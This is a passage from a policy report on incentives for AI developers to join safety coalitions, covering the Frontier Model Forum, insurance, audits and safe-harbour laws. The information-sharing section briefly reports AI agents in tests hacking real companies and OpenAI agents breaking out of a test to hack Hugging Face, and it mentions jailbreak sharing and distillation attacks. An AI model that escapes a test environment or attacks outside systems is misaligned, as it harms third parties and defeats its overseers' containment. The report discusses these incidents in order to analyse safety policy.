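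A developer can be months behind the leaders and still qualify for the Forum, because its model only has to beat models that have been widely available for at least a year. xAI would probably pass that test. The safety duties are fairly light for a company that has kept its Seoul promises, since the company runs its own reviews and decides for itself whether to delay a model. Meta belongs to the Forum even though it refused the EU code and had no government testing agreement in June 2026.

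The Forum publishes much of its work on safety practices on its website. In March 2025 its members signed a separate agreement to share more sensitive information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds, all restricted to members:

- **Flaws** in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- **Threats** from people trying to break into models or manipulate them.
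- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as a new model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve legitimate research or an attack. The update gave no figures for how much each company shared or how many problems this prevented. Because sharing is voluntary, a member could benefit greatly while contributing very little.

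Amazon and Meta joined ten months before the agreement existed, so it cannot have been their reason for joining. They may have expected something like it, because information sharing was part of the Forum's mandate from the start. But the agreement does not seem to have attracted any new members since.

The Forum now plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. A company such as xAI might then receive some of the Forum's most sensitive material without paying fees or meeting the admission rules. This makes sense for safety, because a jailbreak that works on members' models may work on xAI's too, but it would weaken one of the Forum's few exclusive benefits.

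### Copied models and escaped agents

Members may most value information sharing that protects their business. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, to make a cheaper version of their own product. A rival can use the same technique to copy a model's abilities without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary customers.

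In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about such campaigns. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that copiers deliberately spread their activity across several providers, so sharing information should help the companies detect them. An account that looks harmless to Anthropic may look suspicious once OpenAI reports the same customer.

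Such information is a much better club good than a research paper because the coalition can keep it private and its value grows with the membership. It also protects a developer's sales, which matter even to a company with little interest in safety. If copying cost a developer $300 million a year and shared records prevented a tenth of that loss, membership would be worth $30 million a year, enough to offset about nine days of delay at $100 million a month.

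Even here, outsiders get part of the benefit. The three agencies named xAI's Grok among the copied models and let anyone pass on their advice, so xAI did not have to join the Forum to receive it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also publicly describes a campaign that tried to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. Members can still keep the details of individual accounts to themselves, but by excluding xAI they would lose its records and leave copiers an easier target. Copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so the public would suffer too.

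Details of accidents are also worth sharing. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Meta model had been told to hack a fictitious company in a test and instead broke into a real one with the same name. Irregular, a contractor helping with the test, had mistakenly let the model reach the internet. Anthropic said the same mistake by Irregular led to three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked outside companies. If the first developer to discover the problem had promptly told Irregular's other clients, they could have checked their own tests. Meta and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but it is unclear whether either used it to warn the other.

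A members-only channel would also not have carried an important warning that summer. OpenAI's staff did not realise that their agents had broken out of a test a second time until Hugging Face, which is not a Forum member, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it.

Formal incident reports do not solve this problem by themselves. The Frontier Model Forum explains that they usually go from a company to an authority, so other developers may never see them. The Forum also wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information. Antitrust law is one concern, although OpenAI said in September 2026 that it needed no waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

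The same three companies plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). If it also collected the reports, it could give participants a fuller record of accidents than any of them could compile alone.

### What to publish and what to keep

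A coalition could divide what it shares like this:

| What members can share | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for testing and controlling models | Everyone | They do the most good at careless developers |
| Test results | Everyone, once the developer has had time to fix dangerous flaws | Customers and other developers can act on them |
| Urgent warnings about a flaw or an attack | Every developer at risk | Silence would endanger the public |
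| Full incident records and lists of suspicious accounts | Members | They contain trade secrets or customer data, and the coalition can publish the main lessons separately |
| Early access to security tools | Members first | The tools could also help attackers |
| Joint computing power for safety experiments | Members | Two experiments cannot use the same chips at once |

Early access already exists outside any coalition. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), by the Forum's director, describes two programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, that help trusted defenders use advanced models to find and repair software flaws. A coalition could give its members similar access to one another's best tools, which would most help a developer whose own models are weaker at security work. But as with government warnings, members could hardly avoid telling a holdout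 about a serious flaw in its defences.

Computing power is easier to withhold than research, and a shared pool would let members split the cost of safety experiments that none wants to fund alone. The pool would have to be large to influence a frontier developer. Meserole said the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations since its founding. That $10 million would pay for only about three days of delay, though a smaller developer might find a pool of that size more attractive. The coalition would need to approve each experiment in advance, or members could use the computers to improve their products instead.

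## Can insurance terms reward safer developers?

Charging careless developers more for insurance does not endanger the public the way withholding safety methods from them does. Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes when it harms other people. Insurers lose money when their customers have accidents, so they have a commercial reason to charge careful companies less and turn reckless ones away. If joining a safety coalition made accidents less likely, insurers could offer members cheaper or larger policies without any government spending.

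Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for much of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect.

### How insurers change behaviour

An insurer's strongest tool is refusing cover to a company that can't operate without it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Iranian oil as an example. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

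More often, insurers set conditions. In 1896 fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes safety codes that American state and local governments usually adopt. Each tool requires different information, and competition between insurers can weaken it:

| What the insurer does | What it needs to know | How competition affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses cover | Whether the risk is clearly too high | It fails if a rival insurer accepts the customer |
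| Sets conditions, such as outside tests | Which precautions prevent losses, and whether the customer takes them | Rivals can win customers by asking for less |
| Charges more for higher risk | How often accidents happen and what they cost | With good data, prices move towards the real risk; with poor data, insurers may charge too little to gain customers |
| Inspects the customer | How its systems work, which requires access and expert staff | The insurer may not recover the expense if the customer leaves |
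| Investigates losses and refuses some claims | What the customer promised and what went wrong | Customers avoid an insurer known for refusing to pay |

Investigations after accidents could help insurers enforce compliance. A developer that promises its insurer to test every model might skip tests for years without anyone noticing, but after an accident the insurer would examine the developer's records and could refuse to pay. This penalty comes too late to prevent the harm, and the victims may get nothing if the developer is bankrupt.

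Cyber insurance shows how these tools can fail. Organisations rarely had to report attacks, so early insurers struggled to learn how often attacks happened and what they cost, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, described by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers improve their security. Insurers also arguably helped to finance more attacks by reimbursing ransom payments.

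### The case for compulsory cover

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm overall. First, companies must be less careful than they should be. If customers and courts already punish companies for unsafe products, an insurer can do little more. Insurers can help most when accidents are rare and enormous and mainly harm people who never bought the product. Second, the insurer must be able to monitor and influence the companies it insures, which depends on the type of risk and how the insurance market works.

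The standard explanation for carelessness is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year but reduce the developer's expected loss by only $5 million. If the developer had to insure the full $20 billion, and the premium equalled the expected harm, the same precaution would cut its premium by $100 million a year.

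Even with that precaution, the premium would be $100 million a year, a tenth of the developer's assets. Compulsory insurance might effectively ban a company this small from building dangerous models.

The paper found that a lack of assets was not the main problem for the largest companies. It estimated that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers, an amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay themselves. A sudden bill of that size could have bankrupted many startups in 2025, possibly including Anthropic, according to the paper. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

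Rich companies may be careless for other reasons. They are racing for customers, their founders may be overconfident, and managers who stay only a few years will probably be gone before a rare disaster happens. An annual premium makes today's managers pay for part of that distant loss now.

The market is unlikely to supply this cover by itself. According to the paper, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for each claim. It therefore proposes a law requiring the largest developers to carry large amounts of insurance against catastrophes. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a business owns and uses to cover only itself. The paper rejects a broader requirement to buy small amounts of cover for everyday accidents, where insurers could add little.

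Ideally, the developers would share one mutual insurer, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. With no rival insurer, a careless member could not switch to a less strict one.

Such a mutual would itself be a safety coalition, with membership rules, inspectors and a benefit it could withdraw. But its members would be direct competitors, and inspections could expose their trade secrets. It would also have too few members to spread risk well. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would still owe $4 billion.

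The historical evidence is mixed. The paper collects cases in which insurers enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. In other cases, insurers underpriced policies to win business, settled for box-checking or encouraged customers to hide information. Its examples of pricing catastrophic risks come from cyberattacks, pandemics, terrorism and nuclear power, whose operators carry some of the largest policies ever written. These cases show that insurers can make an industry safer, but not how often they do. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, completed the research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and without the company's money.

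### AI exclusions and specialist cover

Most general business policies don't mention AI, so they are usually assumed to cover it. But CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from upcoming policies. By April, regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage.

A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and by July its publisher was drafting another for AI agents. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to remove cover. Insurers don't always use the exclusions they are permitted to use. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own.

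Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*) that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it. She also said that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so she benefits if they believe their existing checks are inadequate. If she is right, an insurer cannot simply reuse its cybersecurity questionnaire for AI.

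A few specialists sell AI cover. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as false outputs and regulatory violations. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to audits against its own standard for AI agents. Munich Re pays when a customer's AI system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Beazley's underwriters ask how a company governs its AI before they agree to insure it.

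These policies may be large enough for a startup or a business that uses AI, but they are tiny for a frontier developer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor noted that sources disputed the figure. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors was $1.5 billion, five times the reported cover.

Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company used some of its own money, but *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) describes the amount as unclear.

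Anthropic published the filing in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the small size of the policies on sale supports this warning.

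### What a discount is worth

Suppose a developer could buy $500 million of cover, more than OpenAI reportedly had. At a rate of 2%, the premium would be $10 million a year, and a 25% discount for safe conduct would save $2.5 million. The 2025 paper uses 2% to 3% as a rough average for American property and casualty insurance, but AI cover could be much more expensive.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At that rate, the discount equals roughly 19 minutes of revenue.

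If Anthropic delayed a major release by a week, customers would keep paying for its existing models, so it would lose only part of that week's revenue. If it lost 5%, the delay would cost about $65 million. That is 26 times the discount, and far more than the $10 million the company would save if its insurance were free. The discount would cover the loss only if it were less than 0.2% of the week's revenue.

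| | Ordinary cover | Compulsory catastrophe cover |
|---|---|---|
| Amount insured | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Premium at 2% | $10 million a year | $400 million a year |
| Saving from a 25% discount | $2.5 million a year | $100 million a year |
| Delay it would offset at $65 million a week | About six hours | About 11 days |

A discount on premiums could affect a large developer's decisions if the law required it to buy a lot of insurance. Under today's policies, the discount might pay for another audit.

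### Why insurers offer so little

Insurers usually rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million in a typical year and rarely more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and a single fault causes every loss, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

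Governments have dealt with similar risks by sharing the largest losses. Britain helped create a pooled fund for terrorism insurance in 1993, after bombings in London, and the United States agreed in 2002 to pay part of the losses from catastrophic terrorist attacks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI, with private insurers paying the first layer. Developers may take less care if they expect taxpayers to pay. The government could reduce that problem by charging each developer a premium based on its risk, as proposed in the 2025 paper.

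Insurers also have little experience of AI losses. The losses CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety.

A database would help insurers price common mistakes, but it would be much less useful for catastrophes. If five developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, that record would be statistically consistent with a yearly risk of about 6% for each. Insurers would have to judge developers from tests, inspections and near misses instead.

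A coalition could give insurers its members' test results and full incident records, in a standard form and under a promise of confidentiality. Insurers might then sell members larger policies because they understood the risk better. A developer outside the coalition could show an insurer its own records, but the insurer would find them harder to interpret without comparable data from other developers.

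Better information would matter less to a company that can insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, for some of their cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive can help a company save for losses, but it gives no outsider a financial reason to inspect the company. Barring pure captives would restore outside inspection, although a developer with $131 billion might still treat the premium as a minor expense.

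A more basic obstacle is that liability insurance covers only damage that a company legally has to pay for. OpenAI's standard contract generally limits what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, although it gives more protection against copyright and patent claims. People without a contract can sue, but they may struggle to prove which company caused the harm, especially when several AI systems contributed to it. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences after OpenAI's agents broke into it. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study in September 2026.

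Europe has not solved this problem either. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability law in 2025.

The 2025 paper proposes a special liability rule for a narrow set of catastrophes. The developer would have to pay even if nobody could prove negligence, no other company would be liable, and the law would cap the total. Insurers would then know whose conduct to examine and how much they might owe. However, premiums would not reflect any damage above the cap, and no insurance could compensate anyone after a disaster that ended civilisation.

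### Which developers could insurance move?

Small developers that sell to businesses are the most likely to respond. The 2025 paper describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a requirement for selling to large companies. If more of those policies exclude AI, a startup without specialist cover may lose contracts. A $25 million policy could be enough to keep those contracts, and the startup would probably accept an audit to get the policy.

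Insurers could also put pressure on frontier developers through the developers' customers. An insurer might cover a bank's use of AI only if the model's developer had passed an outside audit. A holdout of Anthropic's size that lost 1% of its sales this way would lose about $680 million a year, more than 270 times the $2.5 million discount. No major insurer appears to have set such a condition for frontier models, and a bank that depended on one model might choose another insurer instead. Governments could add to the pressure as buyers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require their frontier AI suppliers to have explicit cover for AI risks.

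For most developers, then, getting cover matters more than its price. But a holdout could qualify by taking the same precautions as members without joining the coalition. That would still improve safety, but only where a precaution reduces the claims an insurer expects to pay. An insurer has good reason to reward a developer for containing its agents during tests, but much less reason to reward it for sharing safety research with rivals, unless the insurer covers those rivals too.

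Pressure from business customers would have less effect on Meta, which depends on advertising and can afford to pay most claims itself. xAI has SpaceX's resources behind it. Insurance would probably change either company's conduct only if a law required catastrophe cover, and then neither would have to join a coalition to get it.

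## Do customers or the law reward a safety certificate?

Insurers and customers want to know whether a developer is careful, but few of them can inspect one. An outside auditor can do it for them and issue a certificate. If the certificate brought in sales or protected its holder in court, a safety coalition could use it to attract holdouts. The coalition could also withdraw it from a member that broke the rules without harming the public, and the withdrawal might warn customers.

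### When a certificate tells buyers something

In the 1973 article "Job Market Signaling", the economist Michael Spence explained how a qualification can carry information. In his example, employers can't see which applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree. If less able people find a degree much harder to get, they may decide it isn't worth the effort. A degree is then a reliable sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

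A safety certificate separates careful developers from careless ones on the same condition:

cost to a careful developer < reward for the certificate < cost to a careless developer

Suppose customers' trust in a certificate is worth $50 million a year to a developer. A careful developer already runs the necessary tests, so it spends $20 million on the audit and comes out $30 million ahead. A careless developer would have to build up its testing and security, at a total cost of $80 million, and would lose $30 million. Only the careful developer gets certified, so customers are right to trust the certificate.

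Now suppose the auditor checks only that a developer has written policies, and meeting that requirement costs any developer $5 million. Careful and careless developers both get the certificate. If half of all developers are careless, so are half of the certified ones, and customers have no reason to pay extra for certification. Developers may keep spending the $5 million anyway, because a developer would look suspicious if it were the only one without a certificate.

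Raising the reward to $100 million would persuade the careless developer to get the stricter certificate too. If it spends its $80 million on real testing and security, the result is better than if only the careful developer were certified, because both developers are now careful. If it spends the money on consultants who coach staff through the audit, customers are worse off than before. A coalition therefore needs an audit that developers can't pass more cheaply by faking safety work.

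### What today's certificates examine

The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards organisations published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions and respond when problems emerge. Private firms carry out the audits. CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders.

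AIUC-1, the insurer AIUC's standard for AI agents, applies to one product at a time. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026), auditors review the product's controls every year and testers attack it every quarter. *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that UiPath, which sells automation software, was tested on more than 2,000 scenarios covering business risks such as data protection. The voice company ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests of its agents.

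| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues or audits it | Private certification firms, such as Schellman | AIUC runs the standard; Schellman audited UiPath |
| What auditors examine | How a company manages AI risks | The behaviour and controls of one AI product |
| Known holders | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others | UiPath and ElevenLabs, neither of them a frontier developer |
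| Attention to severe risks | Depends on the company's own risk assessment | Mostly risks to the business using the product |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover only part of a company. Microsoft's includes Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that also offers OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. OpenAI describes a wider scope for its own certificate, covering its consumer and business products and its models.

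Anthropic (2025) called its certificate "independent validation" of its framework for managing AI risks. That is fair, but a company with a good process can still make a bad decision. CEPA points out that the certificate does not rule out misuse of Claude. A developer could in principle assess the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon, record its reasons for accepting that risk, and keep its certificate.

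Meta and xAI are not on CEPA's list, though either may hold a certificate that CEPA does not mention. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows that xAI has completed a security questionnaire for its Grok assistant. A questionnaire is weaker evidence than an audit because the company answers the questions itself.

Neither certificate gives a holdout a reason to join a coalition, since any company can apply for either without accepting shared obligations. A coalition would need its own certificate that covered severe risks and that customers valued more than the existing ones.

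### Four levels of confidence

The four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose could support such a mark. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level, which tells readers how much confidence to place in it:

| Level | What the auditors do | Readiness |
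|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them, mostly about particular systems | Best current practice |
| 2 | See more confidential information and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Gain enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

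A careless developer has the best chance of passing at level 1, where it can influence what the auditors see. No current audit can rule out serious deception, so even a good certificate will sometimes mislead customers.

Certificates also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically if any of those assumptions stops being true. A major new model could trigger a new review, while smaller changes would be monitored automatically.

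Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and would benefit if audits became common. Even so, the paper openly acknowledges how much auditors still can't do.

### Would customers pay for more safety?

Even customers who know exactly how safe a model is may pay for too little safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. They could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model has four steps:

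1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It negotiates a fee with each agency separately.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

In the basic model, the agencies bear the entire cost of accidents, so the developer gains from safety only if it can charge higher fees. Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The developer may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit its training brings to the agencies.

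The shortfall is easiest to see when agencies pay a flat subscription and always do some safety training themselves. Let φ be the developer's bargaining power, from zero to one, and let ρ measure how well its general safety training carries over to the agencies' particular tasks. As a fraction of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit, the developer's safety training is

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

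If φ and ρ are both one half, the developer does only a quarter of that amount. The agencies would collectively gain by paying for more, but they can't arrange this when they negotiate separately.

A certificate would not solve this problem, because the agencies in the model already know how much safety training the developer has done. A minimum standard for the developer's AI model could solve it. Tsoy finds that such a standard never reduces total safety investment, though a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

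Tsoy assumes identical agencies, a single developer and perfect enforcement of any standard. More importantly, Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. The shortfall would probably be worse for catastrophes, because most victims would not be customers of the developer or the agencies. A bank has good reason to pay for an AI model that won't leak its customers' records. But if the same AI model helped someone start a pandemic, the bank would suffer no more than its competitors, and it could not prevent the pandemic by switching to a safer supplier.

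If a developer sold similar products with and without an audit for catastrophic risks, sales data could show whether customers value the audit. Developers' advertising is weaker evidence, but it suggests that customers want security and privacy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows three audit programmes for the company's eight enterprise products, all concerning security and privacy. A spokesman for Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had helped it structure its work on data security, privacy and managing AI risks.

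Certificates also save customers time. ElevenLabs compares AIUC-1 to the security standards that let businesses adopt payment and cloud systems without long checks of each supplier. If a certificate let a developer start a contract worth $10 million a year two months sooner, it would gain about $1.7 million in revenue. That may pay for an audit of one product, but it gives the developer no reason to have the audit cover biological weapons unless customers insist on it.

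### Protection in court

Legislators could make a certificate more valuable by creating a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal liability if it meets a stated standard. California's SB 813 began as such a plan in 2025. Private organisations that the state's attorney general had approved would certify AI models and applications. A company sued over an injury or property damage could defeat the claim by showing that the product was certified at the time, unless the company had acted intentionally.

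Supporters of California's SB 813 argued that private experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, wanted to offer companies some legal protection in return for volunteering to meet a higher standard of care. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's critical analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2025).

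The committee's main objection was that victims would lose their right to compensation. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One car kills a pedestrian. The family could not win damages from either the developer or the company, because neither intended the death.

The committee also feared that certified companies would do only what the certifier required. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $15 million in damages that the developer would otherwise have to pay. Under ordinary liability, the precaution saves the developer a net $5 million. If a certificate halved the damages it owed, the precaution would save only $7.5 million, less than it costs, so the developer would take it only if the certifier required it. Such precautions would then depend on the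 certifier's standards, which it might lower to attract clients.

A good certificate may have some value in court without a new law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, pointed out that a company can already cite compliance with sound safety standards as evidence of reasonable care. A judge or jury can reject a weak certificate. A safe harbour most helps developers whose certificates would not convince a court, and protecting those developers does the least for safety.

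In April 2025, SB 813's author agreed to a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken due care but a victim could overcome the presumption with evidence. Later versions dropped the presumption too. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, and the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no protection in court.

A California law written by State Senator Jerry McNerney requires a state agency to start selecting and regulating independent verification organisations by January 2028. McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary. Governor Newsom also signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported.

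Other states have considered different bargains:

| Proposal | What a developer would do | Protection it would receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | Have a licensed organisation verify its product | Courts presume that it is not liable | In a House committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | No liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly | Experts thought in April 2026 that it was unlikely to pass |
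| Virginia study | Nothing yet | None yet | Legislature ordered a study of verification organisations in 2026 |

Ohio's bill is narrower than the original SB 813, because it protects a developer only against claims about risks that its verifier was licensed to verify and did verify. But a victim would find the presumption in the developer's favour hard to overcome. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), the victim would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The evidence would have to show that the developer had done something specific, such as hiding a newly discovered risk from the verifier, and that this had caused the injury. Much of this evidence would probably be in the developer's own files. Fathom testified for the bill in March 2026, and the bill was still in committee two months later (Ohio House of Representatives, *House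 Bill 628*).

The Illinois bill did not require a certificate. A developer would have qualified by publishing its own documents before releasing a model, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic backed a rival one that would have created a system for reporting incidents. By Spence's reasoning, the Illinois bill would have given a large reward for a nearly worthless signal, because publishing a document is hardly more difficult for a careless developer than for a careful one.

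The value of a safe harbour depends on how much a developer expects to pay in claims. If injury claims cost it $40 million a year and a certificate halved that, the protection would be worth $20 million, about the cost of a six-day delay at $100 million a month. It would be worth far more to a developer that feared a catastrophe, but a catastrophe is also when victims would most need compensation. The SB 813 and Ohio proposals covered only injury and property damage, so neither would have helped Anthropic with its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

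Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the original version of the California bill even though it promised near-total immunity. They complained that its terms were vague and that it shut industry out of the certifying organisations. Both groups represent many kinds of company, so a frontier developer might have disagreed with them. Still, their opposition suggests that companies care about who writes the standard as well as what they get for meeting it.

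Some governments now prefer to require audits instead of rewarding them. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The main duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two members of Congress have circulated a draft federal bill that would require checks twice a year by licensed organisations.

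Where every large developer must have an audit, simply having one no longer impresses customers, though the results still could. Illinois auditors must describe any significant breach of the law, but the public will see only a summary that the developer publishes.

### Who should pay the auditor?

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, shows how badly this arrangement can work. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the experiment in a 2013 article, "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms".

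The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to place about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

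Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at about 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories.

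The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them for high readings. An honest audit of an AI developer might have less effect if nobody acted on the result.

Even so, the experiment casts doubt on rules that rely mainly on disclosure. The regulator in Gujarat knew that factories paid their auditors, yet the false reports continued. Illinois requires auditors to describe their conflicts of interest but lets developers hire them, and companies that signed the White House accord also hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend stronger protections, including standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor and waiting periods before people move between auditing and AI companies. They also want a body that can remove an auditor's accreditation, and more work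 on other ways of paying auditors.

AIUC has a different incentive to be strict. If it certifies and insures a dangerous product, it may have to pay for the damage. That incentive weakens when accidents are rare, because a lenient insurer can collect premiums for years before facing a large claim.

A coalition could copy much of the Gujarat system. Members would pay into a common fund, and the coalition would assign auditors by lot and have a second team repeat some of their tests. If an audit cost $10 million and the second team repeated a tenth of it, the repeated tests would add roughly $1 million.

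Finding the auditors would be harder. Business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent", and if only three firms can examine a frontier developer, choosing one at random offers limited protection. Repeating an AI test can also require access to confidential models, whereas the inspectors in Gujarat only had to measure the smoke again. Reluctant developers may therefore be least willing to seek the most trustworthy certificate, because they would have to show their secrets to a second group of outsiders.

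## What could bring Chinese developers into safety commitments?

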